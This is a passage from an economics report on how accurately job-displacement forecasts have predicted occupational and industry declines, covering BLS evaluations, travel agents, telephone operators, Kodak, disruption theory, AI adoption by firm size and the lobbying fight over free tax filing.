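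According to BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation*, BLS's errors across detailed occupations for 2014–24 totaled 19.6 percentage points, and the naïve model's totaled 21.1. Each misplaced job counts twice, once in the occupation that got too many and once in the one that got too few, so BLS put about 9.8 percent of jobs in the wrong occupation and the naïve model about 10.6 percent. BLS's research reduced the error by 7 percent relative to the naïve model, compared with 4 percent in the previous evaluation, for 2012–22.

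BLS also reports that it correctly projected whether employment would grow or shrink in 86 percent of occupational groups in 2014–24, which works out to 19 of the 22 major groups, such as office work or healthcare support. But 18 of the 22 grew, so a forecaster who expected every group to grow would have scored 82 percent. The score for 2012–22 was 77 percent, though between the two evaluations BLS changed how it matches old and new occupation codes, so the rise may not mean that its forecasts improved.

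Predicting which occupations will grow faster than the whole economy is harder. BLS reports that it got this right 52 percent of the time for occupations in 2008–18 and 67 percent of the time for occupational groups in 2012–22. It sensibly advises readers to look at the direction and relative size of its projected changes instead of the exact numbers, but 52 percent is close to what tossing a coin would give.

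Smaller units are harder to forecast. The Cleveland Fed's *Estimating Occupational Employment* (2026), by Kyle Fee and Theresa Dunne, compares projections with outcomes for 647 occupations in 36 states between 2014 and 2024. BLS's national projections missed these outcomes by an average of 28.2 percentage points, although the average occupation grew by only 8.3 percent, and got the direction right about 60 percent of the time. Extending each occupation's trend from 2009 to 2014 did worse, with an average miss of 34.7 points and the right direction only half the time. Some of these misses come from local conditions and small state samples, so they exaggerate the errors in the national figures.

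BLS's *Industry Projections Evaluation* reports that the agency correctly projected whether employment would rise or fall in 69 percent of sectors for 2014–24. It expected four of the 16 sectors, manufacturing, utilities, information and the federal government, to lose jobs, but all four gained them. It also expected mining to grow slightly, but mining shrank. BLS made these errors even though it is a cautious forecaster with no commercial incentive to exaggerate.

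### The collapses that BLS missed

BLS also made many errors in the other direction. Wyatt compared its 1996 projections with employment in 2006, and the table shows some of the results.

| Occupation or industry | 1996 | Projected for 2006 | Actual in 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel arrangement (industry) | 212,900 | 277,200 | 167,300 |
| Travel agents | 142,300 | 176,400 | 101,200 |
| Newspapers (industry) | 442,300 | 394,900 | 360,300 |
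| Telephone operators | 81,400 | 43,200 | 26,700 |
| Word processors and typists | 652,500 | 552,100 | 179,000 |
| Film projectionists | 8,400 | 4,600 | 11,500 |
| Bank tellers | 545,400 | 550,000 | 607,600 |

Wyatt's full table has about 240 occupations, and 37 of them lost at least a quarter of their jobs. BLS had expected 21 of those 37 to grow. It had projected job losses of a quarter or more for only seven occupations, and was right about three: telephone operators, computer operators and proofreaders. Three of the other four grew, including oil-rig labourers, whom a rise in the oil price kept in work.

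New definitions partly explain some of the 37 falls. Four are in management, where the government had narrowed the meaning of "manager". Without those four, there are still 33 steep falls, and BLS missed most of them. Heppner similarly finds that BLS often gets the direction right but has understated the total change in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three.

On average, though, BLS beat all four of Wyatt's naïve models for occupations. Its typical error across occupations, weighted by size, was 15.3 percent, against 16.1 to 21.2 percent for the naïve models. The assumption that nothing would change did slightly better than BLS on direction, with 67.7 percent right against 66.2 percent. Because most occupations don't collapse, a forecaster can have a good average score and still miss nearly every collapse.

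### Travel agents

In 1996 most travellers needed a travel agent to search the airlines' reservation systems, and access to these systems was the agencies' main complementary asset. Expedia and Travelocity opened that year and gave customers the same access at home. Airlines soon sold tickets on their own sites as well.

Travel agencies earned less even from customers who stayed. Airlines had paid them a commission on each ticket, but had less reason to once people could book for themselves. The airlines cut the rate in stages, and the big American carriers stopped paying standard commissions in 2002. BLS had projected that the number of travel agents would grow 24 percent by 2006, but it fell 29 percent.

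The attacks of September 2001 and the airline slump that followed caused part of the decline in travel agents' jobs. No website could do flight attendants' work, yet their number fell by 27 percent between 1996 and 2006, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics had expected it to rise by 35 percent. But Americans took more flights in 2006 than in 1996, so the agents had lost share in a market that had not shrunk.

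BLS then made a similar mistake about the airlines' own staff. It projected that the number of reservation and ticket agents would grow by 8 percent between 2008 and 2018, but the number fell by 20.5 percent. Handel notes that websites had taken over many of the agents' functions. Airlines saved money on staff by adopting online booking, while independent agencies lost customers to it, and jobs fell at both.

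### Newspapers

BLS correctly forecast that newspapers would lose jobs, but it projected a fall of 11 percent and the actual fall was 19 percent. Much of the decline came from losing classified advertisements, the small paid notices for jobs, cars and flats, to websites. Monster took job advertisements, and Craigslist carried most notices free. A person looking for a flat could search a website faster than a printed page, and did not need the rest of the newspaper. Newspapers had used the income from these notices to help pay for reporting.

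The effect on journalists came late. In Wyatt's figures, the number of reporters and correspondents barely changed, from 59,800 in 1996 to 59,200 in 2006, so the early losses must have fallen mostly on other newspaper staff. Some of those jobs would probably have disappeared anyway as printing became more automated. The number of journalists then fell by 28 percent between 2008 and 2018, whereas BLS had projected a fall of 6 percent. Handel blames the internet and social media for reducing readership and advertising revenue.

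An exposure score for journalists in 1996, based on the tasks in their job, would have been low. It would have missed the threat because software displaced the advertisements that paid their wages without having to write any news stories.

### Telephone operators

In the early 1900s, operating a telephone switchboard was among the most common jobs for American women. Operators connected each call by hand. Automatic switches, which let callers make the connection themselves, dated from the 1880s. But AT&T, which dominated the American telephone business, began installing them only in the late 1910s and took decades to finish.

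AT&T was slow to replace its telephone operators with automatic switches, although operators at one time made up more than half of its workforce and it had a strong reason to save on labour. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, explain that AT&T had built nearly every other part of its business around the operators, so it had to adapt both the company and the switches before the two could work together. Even then, the switches were profitable only in larger markets, so they spread as the technology improved and service areas grew. A forecaster who saw the first switches and predicted the end of the operators would have been right about the task and the occupation, but decades too early.

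Between 1920 and 1940 AT&T replaced operators with switches in more than half of the country's network. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) compared cities that changed over at different times to measure the effect on workers. Automation eliminated most of the operators' jobs. Young women who reached working age afterwards were no less likely to have a job, because clerical and service work grew enough to make up for the loss. But ten years later, women who were operators when their city changed over were more likely than similar women elsewhere to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work.

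AT&T adapted successfully and remained the largest American company for most of the century. It replaced its telephone operators itself, which makes it a clearer case than banking of a firm benefiting from a technology that displaced its workers. Forecasts underestimated the decline even near its end. In 1996 BLS expected the number of operators to fall by almost half within ten years, but it fell by two thirds.

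### Starting odds for a new forecast

These records can supply a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to give a starting probability for a new one. The best class is for occupations, because Handel's figures cover many of them over nearly two decades.

A strict displacement forecast claims that an occupation will lose most of its jobs. In Handel's data, 3 percent of occupations shrank by half or more per decade. About 12 percent shrank by at least 30 percent per decade, a pace that eliminates half of the jobs in twenty years. So the starting odds that a strict forecast is right are about 3 percent over ten years and 12 percent over twenty.

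Large occupations are less likely to shrink steeply. Among those with more than 250,000 jobs in 1999, under 1 percent of jobs were in occupations shrinking fast enough to halve in a decade, and about 6 percent were in occupations on course to halve in twenty years. Forecasts about cashiers or lorry drivers concern occupations of this size. Steep falls in small occupations eliminated few jobs in total, since the median American occupation had only about 54,000 jobs in 2019.

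These odds include falls from every cause, such as offshoring, imports and revised definitions, so the odds of displacement by technology alone were lower. They also come from a period when the main new technologies were office software and the internet. If AI improves and spreads faster than those did, the right odds for the next twenty years will be higher, but forecasters can't work out how much higher from the past figures.

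The weight a forecast deserves depends on the forecaster's record. BLS projected that employment would fall by at least a quarter between 1996 and 2006 in seven occupations, and it was right about three of them, or 43 percent. Among all the occupations Wyatt compared, about 15 percent had falls that large. Seven cases are too few to trust the exact figure, but a forecast of steep decline from a cautious source should probably be taken seriously. The examples in popular books on automation did no better than chance. BLS missed 34 of the 37 steep falls that happened, so the lack of such a projection is weak reassurance.

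Forecasts of decline did best for industries that had already been shrinking for years. The ten industries that BLS expected to shrink fastest between 1996 and 2006, which included clothing, footwear and coal mining, all lost jobs. Clothing and footwear lost them mainly because of imports, so the forecasts succeeded more at spotting decline than at foreseeing automation. Forecasters did worst where the technology was new or the threat was to an industry's income, as it was for travel agents and newspapers.

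Whole sectors have been much steadier than occupations. Manufacturing, the worst of the 11 broad divisions Wyatt compared, lost 17 percent of its jobs in ten years. A forecast that a technology will remove most of a major sector's jobs within a decade therefore has no precedent in that record, though two or three decades of data on so few sectors can't rule out such a loss.

None of these evaluations covers individual firms. AT&T and the travel agencies both faced a machine that could do their staff's main task, but the firms had opposite results, so an occupation's odds of displacement are a poor guide to how its employers will fare.

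## Why do some established firms absorb a new technology while others fail?

AT&T owned the network that automatic switches ran on, so it could replace its operators and keep its customers. Travel agencies owned almost nothing that online booking needed. Even a firm that owns what a new technology needs may not adopt it, because doing so can destroy its existing profits or because its staff may not know how to make the technology work.

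### What an incumbent gains by switching

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that a monopolist gains less from a new technology than a newcomer would, because the monopolist gives up its old profits when it switches. Economists call this the replacement effect. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied in 1982 that the comparison changes if a rival could get the technology instead. The monopolist then risks losing its monopoly, and will pay more to keep the rival out than the rival will pay to get in, because one monopolist earns more than two competing firms combined. Economists call this the efficiency effect. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006) reviews both arguments.

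One example can show both effects. Suppose one firm sells a service, and customers buy 100 − P units a day at a price of P dollars. With the old technology, each unit costs the firm $60, so its most profitable price is $80. It sells 20 units and makes $400 a day. A new technology would cut the cost to $40, and the firm would then charge $70, sell 30 units and make $900 a day.

If a newcomer had sole rights to the technology, the old firm could still sell at $60, so the newcomer would have to charge slightly less. The newcomer would sell about 40 units at a margin of about $20 each and make roughly $800.

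| Who gets the technology | Incumbent's daily profit | Newcomer's daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $400 | $0 |
| The incumbent | $900 | $0 |
| The newcomer | $0 | $800 |

If no rival can get a new technology, an incumbent that would raise its profit from $400 to $900 by adopting it gains only $500, while a newcomer in its place would gain $800. The incumbent therefore has less incentive to adopt, which is Arrow's result. If a newcomer is certain to get the technology unless the incumbent does, the incumbent would earn $900 with it and nothing without it, so it can outbid the newcomer, as Gilbert and Newbery argued.

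Most real cases lie in between, because the incumbent isn't sure that the newcomer will succeed. If q is the probability that the newcomer succeeds, adopting the technology is worth 500 + 400q dollars a day to the incumbent. That exceeds the newcomer's $800 only if q is above 75 percent. In Jennifer Reinganum's fuller 1983 model, spending on research raises a firm's chance of success without guaranteeing it, and the incumbent often invests less than the newcomer. An incumbent that seems complacent may therefore be responding sensibly to a threat that looks unlikely.

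The incumbent also loses its bidding advantage if the technology is good enough. Suppose it cut the cost to $10. Its owner could charge $55, the most profitable price, and the incumbent could not compete at its old cost of $60. Either firm would make $2,025 with the technology, so the incumbent would have no reason to bid more than the newcomer.

The number of incumbents also matters for forecasts. Gilbert and Newbery assumed only one, but when an industry has many similar firms, none has a monopoly to protect, and a newcomer may bid more than any of them for a small cost saving. Incumbents also gain more when they can sell the old and new products side by side to different customers, as banks did with branches and apps.

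Igami (2011), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, studied why established hard disk makers generally moved from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives later than newcomers in the 1980s and 1990s. Igami built a model of the industry from data for 1981 to 1998, then simulated how firms would have behaved if they had ignored one incentive at a time. Fear of cannibalising sales of the older drives explained at least 51 percent of the delay, even though incumbents could develop the new drives more cheaply and had strong reasons to get ahead of their rivals. The figure comes from one industry and depends on the model, but it suggests that some delays that look like sluggish management are decisions based on profit.

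### Buying the challenger

An incumbent that can buy a new technology doesn't have to invent it. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, argued that if firms can sell patents, a newcomer that is better at research will win the patent race. In Salant's example, the newcomer could then sell the technology to the incumbent for the equivalent of $800 to $900 a day, leaving both better off than if they competed.

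The incumbent may also buy a technology to stop its development. Suppose the newcomer's technology is unfinished, and completing it would cost the equivalent of $600 a day. The newcomer would finish it, because it would earn $800 a day and clear $200. The incumbent would not finish it, because the technology would add only $500 a day to its profits. But the incumbent would lose its $400 a day if the newcomer finished it. It can therefore offer the newcomer, say, $300 a day, which is more than the newcomer would clear alone, and shelve the project.

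In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma looked for cases where drug companies bought a potential competitor's drug to stop its development. Companies were less likely to continue developing a drug they had bought if it overlapped with one they already sold, especially if they faced little competition or their own patent had years left. The researchers estimated that 5.3 to 7.4 percent of the acquisitions in their sample were made for this purpose. Companies can have good scientific reasons to drop a drug, but those don't explain why overlap makes so much difference.

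The same estimate implies that more than nine in ten of the purchases had some other purpose. Disney, for example, bought the computer animation company Pixar and kept making films with it. An incumbent that buys technology to use it may survive while its workers lose their jobs, as happened to hand animators, whereas shelving the technology also keeps workers in their jobs for longer.

### Assets that keep their value

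The profit calculation assumes that the incumbent and the newcomer could use the technology equally well. David Teece's *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) explains why they often can't. If others can copy an invention easily, most of the profit goes to whoever owns the complementary assets, such as marketing, competitive manufacturing and after-sales support (quoted in *When Dinosaurs Fly*, 2018). One of Teece's cases is the British company EMI, which introduced the CT scanner in the early 1970s. It lacked the sales and service network that hospitals needed, and General Electric and others drove it out of the business within a decade.

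Tripsas (1997), in *Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction*, studied the makers of typesetting machines between 1886 and 1990. In that time the machines went from casting lines of hot metal to photographing letters, then forming them digitally, then drawing them with lasers. Each change made much of the makers' engineering knowledge obsolete. Established firms spent heavily on the new machines, so a lack of investment doesn't explain why some failed. Their early designs were often worse than the newcomers', but they owned typefaces that printers and newspapers wanted to keep using. Tripsas concluded that a firm's success depended on the combination of investment, technical ability and specialised complementary assets, such as these typefaces, and that the assets could protect a firm while it learned the new technology.

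A forecaster should therefore ask whether customers will still need the asset after the change. Customers still needed retailers' shops when orders moved online, but they no longer needed travel agents' access to reservation systems. Cozzolino and Rothaermel (2018) argue that incumbents do best to cooperate with one another against newcomers when a new technology replaces their complementary assets. When the assets survive and only the technical knowledge is out of date, incumbents often work with newcomers instead. Large drug companies did this with biotechnology firms, which had new science but no sales force or experience of getting drugs approved.

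### When the parts fit together differently

A firm can fail even when it understands every part of the new product. Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark explained how in *Architectural Innovation* (1990). An architectural innovation changes how a product's parts work together but leaves the parts much the same. Established firms build their knowledge of those connections into their departments, routines and the questions engineers think to ask one another. When the connections change, the routines lead engineers to work on the wrong problems, and the firm may not notice because the parts look familiar.

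Henderson and Clark studied makers of the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon chips. Kasper Instruments led the market for machines that pressed a mask, a sheet carrying the pattern, against the chip. Newer machines held the mask a tiny distance away, which avoided damage but required much more precise control of the gap. Kasper added the gap to its existing design, but the resulting machine worked poorly. When Canon brought out a successful machine, Kasper's engineers examined it and dismissed it as a copy of their own, missing the changes in how the parts worked together. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

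Gans argues in *The Other Disruption* (2017) that only newer phone makers such as Samsung could reorganise around the iPhone's design quickly enough to challenge it. He thinks a new design that forces firms to reorganise is arguably more dangerous to incumbents than a change in what customers want. But some firms have survived such changes repeatedly, and Gans recommends that design teams work closely together instead of each owning one component.

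### Kodak and Fujifilm

In the late twentieth century Kodak and Fujifilm were the two largest makers of photographic film. Digital cameras destroyed most of that market, and Kodak filed for bankruptcy in 2012 while Fujifilm prospered. A Kodak engineer had built the first digital camera in 1975, yet the popular explanation for Kodak's failure is that its managers didn't see digital photography coming.

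Willy Shih, who ran Kodak's consumer digital business, rejects this account in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline*. He writes that Kodak's managers constantly tracked how fast digital was replacing film. Their problem was that film had been profitable because it was hard to make, while digital cameras were much easier to make. Kodak coated plastic sheets 60 inches wide with up to 24 layers of chemicals, in the dark, as they moved at 300 feet a minute. Only Fujifilm and Agfa-Gevaert had the expertise and scale to compete seriously. A good engineer could assemble a digital camera from standard parts, including general-purpose chips that anyone could buy. Kodak's expertise therefore gave it little advantage, and hundreds of firms could enter the market.

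Kodak sold digital cameras successfully for a time, with 28 percent of the North American market according to *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation* (King, 2017). But margins were thin, customers no longer bought film, and camera phones soon took most of the sales. Film production was also hard to scale down gradually. Yearly sales of one type of film fell below the amount Kodak made in a single batch, so each roll became more expensive to produce.

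Fujifilm also made digital cameras, but it survived mainly by using its knowledge of chemicals and thin coatings in other products, including cosmetics and films for flat-panel displays. By 2017 it was a $21 billion business, and digital cameras made up about 5 percent of it. Its chief executive called digital photography "a small business and not enough to support a big company".

Diversifying does not guarantee survival. Kodak had spent billions of dollars on copiers and pharmaceuticals before the 1990s. It also owned a large chemicals business, Eastman Chemical, which became a major company after Kodak spun it off in 1994. Two firms, Kodak and Fujifilm, are too few to show which decision mattered most, and it is easy to see the survivor's choices as wise in hindsight. Fujifilm's survival is also not evidence against the prediction that digital cameras would destroy the film business, since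 its film workers needed other jobs just as Kodak's did.

### Retreating to a niche

An incumbent can also keep selling the old technology to fewer customers. Adner and Snow (2010), in *'Old' Technology Responses to 'New' Technology Threats*, distinguish racing, in which a firm tries to improve the old product enough to beat the new one, from retreating, in which it looks for customers who still prefer the old product. They argue that a new technology reveals differences among customers that nobody had noticed while they all bought the same product.

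*Niche Markets for Obsolete Technologies* (Klein, 2009) describes how hospitals kept using one-way pagers after most people had mobile phones, because the pagers' low-powered signals work better around medical equipment and interfere with it less. Swiss makers of mechanical watches moved to a more profitable niche. In 1983, fourteen years after the first quartz watch, observers thought the mechanical watch was dead. *Mechanisms of Technology Re-Emergence and Identity Change in a Mature Field* (Raffaelli, 2013) traces how its makers revived it as a luxury product. By 2008 the Swiss led the world in watch exports by value.

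The revival of Swiss watchmaking came too late for most of its workers. The industry employed about 90,000 people in 1970 and little more than 30,000 by the mid-1980s. A niche can support a good business with far fewer people, so a forecast of job losses can come true even though the old product survives.

### Do old technologies improve under threat?

Some historians of technology claim that an old technology improves faster once a new one threatens it. They call this the sailing ship effect, after the idea that nineteenth-century builders greatly improved sailing ships in response to steam. If the effect is common, forecasters who compare a new machine with the current version of the old one will expect displacement too soon.

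Arnold Cooper and Dan Schendel studied 22 firms in seven industries in 1976. They found that in every industry the old technology reached its highest stage of development after the new one had arrived (quoted in Pearson 2016). This shows that the old technologies kept improving, but not that the threat from the new ones caused the improvement, which is known as the sailing ship effect. Howells (2002), in *The Response of Old Technology Incumbents to Technological Competition*, re-examined two cases that others had treated as good examples of the effect and found it in neither. Mendonça (2013), in *The "sailing ship effect"*, found no sign of it even among sailing ships, although later statistical work on the same ships did find signs of it.

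Daniel Snow's research, as described by the business strategy writer Rita McGrath, offers two other reasons why an old technology may seem to improve. Firms may borrow components or methods developed for the new technology. The old technology may also disappear first from the uses it suits worst. Suppose an old engine does 20 miles per gallon in lorries and 30 in cars, and sells equally in both. If lorry makers switch to a new engine, the old engine's average rises from 25 to 30 without any change to its design.

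Forecasters don't need to settle the dispute over causes, because an old technology that keeps improving will delay displacement either way. The length of the delay varies widely. In *Innovation ecosystems and the pace of substitution*, Adner and Kapoor studied ten generations of chip-printing machines sold under similar conditions. Some new generations dominated the market after one year, others took ten, and some never did. They attribute much of this variation to whether the surrounding equipment was ready for the new machines and whether improving that equipment could extend the life of the old ones.

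### Christensen's theory of disruption

The best-known theory of why good firms fail came from Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School, who began by studying disk drives. In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), he found that established makers usually led in what he called sustaining innovations, which gave existing customers more of what they already valued, such as capacity. Newcomers led in disruptive innovations, drives that were worse by those measures but smaller, lighter or tougher.

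According to the theory of disruptive innovation, companies improve their products faster than most customers' needs grow, until ordinary customers pay for more than they can use. A newcomer then offers something simpler and cheaper to the least profitable customers, or to people who had bought nothing before. The incumbent could make the cheaper product, but its managers can earn more by serving their best customers, so they give up the low end. The newcomer improves its product and moves up the market, and at each step the incumbent has the same reason to retreat. Small steel mills, for example, began with cheap reinforcing bars, which the big steelmakers were content to give up, and later made more profitable kinds of steel.

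Christensen's definition of "disruption" is narrower than the everyday one. Hutt (2016) reports that Christensen said Uber was not an example. Yet Stratechery's *Beyond Disruption* points out that Uber took riders from taxi companies and sharply reduced the value of taxi permits. A business can therefore face a serious threat that is not disruptive in Christensen's sense.

In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015), Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested the theory on all 77 cases that Christensen and Michael Raynor had used as examples in two books. They asked at least one expert on each case whether it matched four elements of the theory.

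| Element of the theory | Cases that matched, out of 77 |
|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 53 |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 17 |
| Incumbents could have responded but failed to | 47 |
| Incumbents floundered as a result | 48 |
| All four | 7 |

Only 7 cases, 9 percent of the total, matched all four elements. If the elements were unrelated, between 4 and 5 cases would have matched by chance, so the result gives little reason to think that they form a single process. The weakest element was the idea that firms offer customers more than they need. One expert asked whether this would mean "too little risk of death" in surgery.

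The most useful number for a forecaster is the 48 cases in which incumbents floundered, meaning they lost a substantial share of the market. Christensen and Raynor chose the full set of cases to illustrate disruption, so incumbents probably did worse in it than in a random set of industries facing a new technology. Even so, incumbents avoided floundering in 38 percent of the full set.

King and Baatartogtokh found other reasons for many of the failures. Bethlehem Steel had promised pensions and health care that it could no longer afford once foreign competition arrived. Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric, doubted that anyone could have saved it. In at least 40 percent of the cases, changes in economies of scale left room for fewer firms. In at least 30 percent, newcomers outnumbered incumbents. If one incumbent and twenty newcomers each have a 10 percent chance of finding the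 right business model, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one newcomer will find it.

### The defence of the theory

Christensen's supporters object to the test. Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere argues in *Debating Disruptive Innovation*, which he published with Bienenstock and Zuckerman, that the theory has more than four elements, that King and Baatartogtokh consulted only 79 experts for 77 industries, and that more than 40 articles had already tested the theory. The small number of experts is a fair criticism, because one person's judgement decided most cases. But random errors would have to be very common for the test to find only 7 matches if most cases really fit the theory.

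*Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) cites predictions made in advance as evidence for the theory of disruptive innovation. In 2004 Christensen and two co-authors predicted how new technologies would affect incumbents in six industries, and the outcomes matched in four. This is weak evidence, since coin flips would match at least four about a third of the time. Raynor also used the theory to predict which of 48 new ventures at the chipmaker Intel would survive, without knowing the results. He expected a venture to succeed if it improved on a product in a market where Intel was already established, or if it was disruptive and Intel had given it an independent unit. His predictions did significantly better than chance. This is stronger evidence, but it comes from one company and concerns whether ventures survived, not whether incumbents lost their markets.

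Some of the theory's predictions have also been wrong. In 2003 Christensen and Raynor expected ultrasound to displace imaging that uses radiation, but better X-ray tomography and then MRI limited ultrasound to specialised uses such as prenatal care. Christensen and colleagues say that incumbents can survive by setting up an independent unit for the new business. But Kodak did so in the mid-1990s, and although it gained a leading share in digital cameras, they could not replace the profits from film.

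Christensen and Arrow disagree about why incumbents hold back. Christensen blamed the way managers choose projects, which an independent unit might fix. Arrow argued that the new product is worth less to an incumbent than to a new entrant, and a separate unit doesn't change that for the company as a whole. Igami estimates that Arrow's explanation accounts for about half of the delay in disk drives, the industry where Christensen's theory began.

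### Which firms are adopting AI

Large American firms are adopting AI faster than small ones. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17 to 20 percent of businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. Your AI Reference's *Census data shows AI adoption gap between large and small U.S. firms* (2026), which uses the same survey, reports a rate of 37 percent among firms with at least 250 employees and below 20 percent among those with four or fewer. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* shows a similar gap in August, with more than a third of the largest firms and about a fifth of the smallest using AI.

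The gap is wider in office-based industries. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), 50 to 60 percent of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used AI around the end of 2025. Many forecasters expect the most disruption in these sectors, and their biggest firms are among the earliest users.

Among firms that had adopted AI, 57 percent used it in three or fewer business functions, such as sales. The survey counts a firm as a user whether it has given one team a chatbot or rebuilt its operations. Adoption does not guarantee successful adaptation. Kasper, for example, was ruined by a new feature it had adopted. Comparisons with earlier years are also unreliable, because the Census Bureau widened its question in November 2025 from AI use in producing goods or services to AI use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

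Size is only a rough guide to which firms are incumbents, since a young company can be large and a family firm with ten staff may be fifty years old. These figures sort firms by size, not age, so they can't show whether older firms lag behind younger ones of the same size.

Cash machines are a precedent for how a gap in adoption between large and small firms could affect competition. Hannan and McDowell (1990), in *The Impact of Technology Adoption on Market Structure*, found that local banking became more concentrated where large banks installed the machines and tended to become less concentrated where small banks did. If AI has a similar effect, the current gap will help the biggest firms gain market share, mostly from smaller incumbents. However, AI may spread differently, since a small firm can rent a powerful model for a few dollars, while a small bank had to buy its own machines.

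### Signs to look for

Before the outcome is known, a forecaster can use company accounts, price lists and product reviews to check most of the conditions that help or harm an incumbent.

| What to check | Favours absorption | Favours failure |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from the old product | Small, or likely to last alongside the new one | Large, and the new product would replace it |
| Rivals | A credible rival is about to enter | The threat still looks remote |
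| Complementary assets | Customers of the new product still need them | Customers can go round them |
| Design of the new product | It fits existing teams and processes | Its parts work together in a new way |
| Barriers to entry | The new product is hard to make or needs a licence | Anyone can assemble it from bought parts |
| Fixed costs | The firm can shrink as sales fall | Pensions, leases or large plants remain |

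One condition in the table can outweigh the rest, so the conditions can't simply be added up. Kodak had a famous brand, strong research and early warning, but digital cameras were so easy for other firms to make that even winning the market brought in little money. The evidence is also stronger for some conditions than for others. Igami measured the effect of existing profits directly, while the advice about product design and fixed costs rests mainly on cases that researchers chose after they knew which firms had failed.

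The type of technology can also help predict when its effects will arrive. Birkinshaw (2023), in *How incumbent firms respond to emerging technologies*, distinguishes technologies that change how a firm makes its product from those that change how customers use it. The first group tends to take effect slowly and predictably, with incumbents following similar strategies at different speeds. Changes in customer behavior are faster and more volatile. Bank tellers experienced both, first with the cash machine and then with the banking app.

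## How far can lobbying, licensing and labour contracts hold automation back?

Workers can't buy the machine that threatens their jobs, and some firms, like the travel agencies, own little that the new technology needs. Both can still turn to political defence through lobbying, licensing and labour contracts, each of which affects a forecast differently.

When a licence or ban limits who may use a technology, few people will use it for the restricted purpose until the rule changes, however good the technology gets. A forecaster therefore has to estimate when the rule will change, which may be long after the technology is ready.

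Rules won by lobbying usually raise a newcomer's costs through fees, tests or paperwork. If the cost of a machine falls 20 percent a year, a rule that adds 25 percent to the cost delays the machine by one year, and a rule that doubles the cost delays it by about three. Such rules cause only a short delay when a technology is getting cheaper quickly, unless the lobby can keep the newcomer out altogether.

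A labour contract can fix staffing levels or bar certain equipment for a set term. Forecasters therefore know when these restrictions are due to end, though the two sides may renew them.

### Free tax filing

Most wealthy countries long ago made filing a tax return simple and free for most people, according to ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom. Many Americans pay for software or a preparer. In 2002 the Bush administration proposed that the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, offer a free way to file online. Intuit, which makes the leading tax software, TurboTax, lobbied Congress and the White House against the plan. The agency's commissioner, Charles Rossotti, also opposed it, because he thought Congress would never fund the staff to answer millions of questions about software.

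The tax software companies then agreed to offer free federal filing to 60 percent of taxpayers through a programme called Free File. In return, the IRS promised in writing that it "will not compete" with them.

A smaller company, TaxAct, soon upset the arrangement by offering free filing to everyone, and Free File grew to about 5 million users in 2005. The Justice Department warned that an agreement among the companies to restrict free offers would probably be price fixing, but said that the IRS could legally impose a limit. The IRS then set an income cap of $50,000, partly because it feared that free filing would put software firms out of business. By 2019 Free File had only 2.8 million users.

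The IRS's promise not to compete expired in 2019, according to Money Digest's *The Easy Tax Filing System The IRS Is Getting Rid Of*, but Gioino (2026), in *How a free tax filing system from the government went from 296,000*, credits the Biden administration with ending it. In 2022 Congress gave the IRS $15 million to study a free system of its own. The resulting system, Direct File, was available in 12 states in 2024 and 25 in 2025. The IRS accepted 140,803 returns through it in the first year and 296,531 in the second.

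The Trump administration suspended Direct File in October 2025. The Treasury Department's *Report on the Replacement of Direct File* (2025) gave low use and a cost of at least $138 per return as the reasons, and recommended strengthening Free File instead. But Free File was more than two decades old, and only 2.7 million of the 98 million eligible households, or 2.8 percent, used it that year. About 0.9 percent of those eligible for Direct File used it in its second year.

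Government auditors made the case look less clear on both cost and use. TIGTA's *Direct File Activity for the 2025 Filing Season* (2026), from the Treasury's inspector general for tax, put spending at $16.2 million for the fiscal year up to May 2025, or about $55 per return. The Treasury's total was at least $41 million, perhaps because it covered a longer period, and both figures leave out some support costs. Direct File's managers blamed the low use on a lack of outreach and on news stories in February 2025 that the programme had already ended. However, 59 percent of the 751,000 people who registered didn't file a return through it, in some cases because they were ineligible.

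Intuit and H&R Block, the two largest companies in the market, have spent about $103 million on federal lobbying since 2003, Gioino reports. Lobbyists don't have to itemise their spending by issue (Fortune, 2023), so some of that money went on other matters. Even the full sum is small compared with what the companies stood to lose. The Treasury calculated that Direct File's first users avoided $5.6 million in fees, or about $40 each. If a tenth of the 32 million people eligible in 2025 had saved that much, the industry would have lost about $128 million in one year.

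The delay had causes besides lobbying. Rossotti's worry about funding was reasonable, and many Republicans object in principle to a tax collector that also prepares returns. Intuit also calls this a conflict of interest, and adds that free options already exist. Supporters of Direct File reply that the IRS decides how much tax people owe no matter who fills in the form. Bloomberg Government's *IRS Moves to Boost Tax Software After Industry Lobbying Push* (2025) notes that the industry had backed the Republican promise to close the programme.

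Direct File, the government's free tax-filing system, arrived 22 years after the first proposal and lasted two seasons. It could return, since the IRS has already built it. In April 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced a bill to revive it, and in November the public policy scholar Donald Moynihan also argued for reviving it in *Time to Resurrect Direct File?* (2026).

Keeping the government out hasn't kept prices up for everyone. In October 2026 Intuit itself launched a product with free federal filing and a flat $15 charge for state returns (Bacudo, 2026, *Intuit launches Credit Karma Tax with free federal filing*). The product is part of Credit Karma, Intuit's personal finance service, so Intuit can presumably earn money from those customers in other ways.

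### Cranes on the East and Gulf coasts

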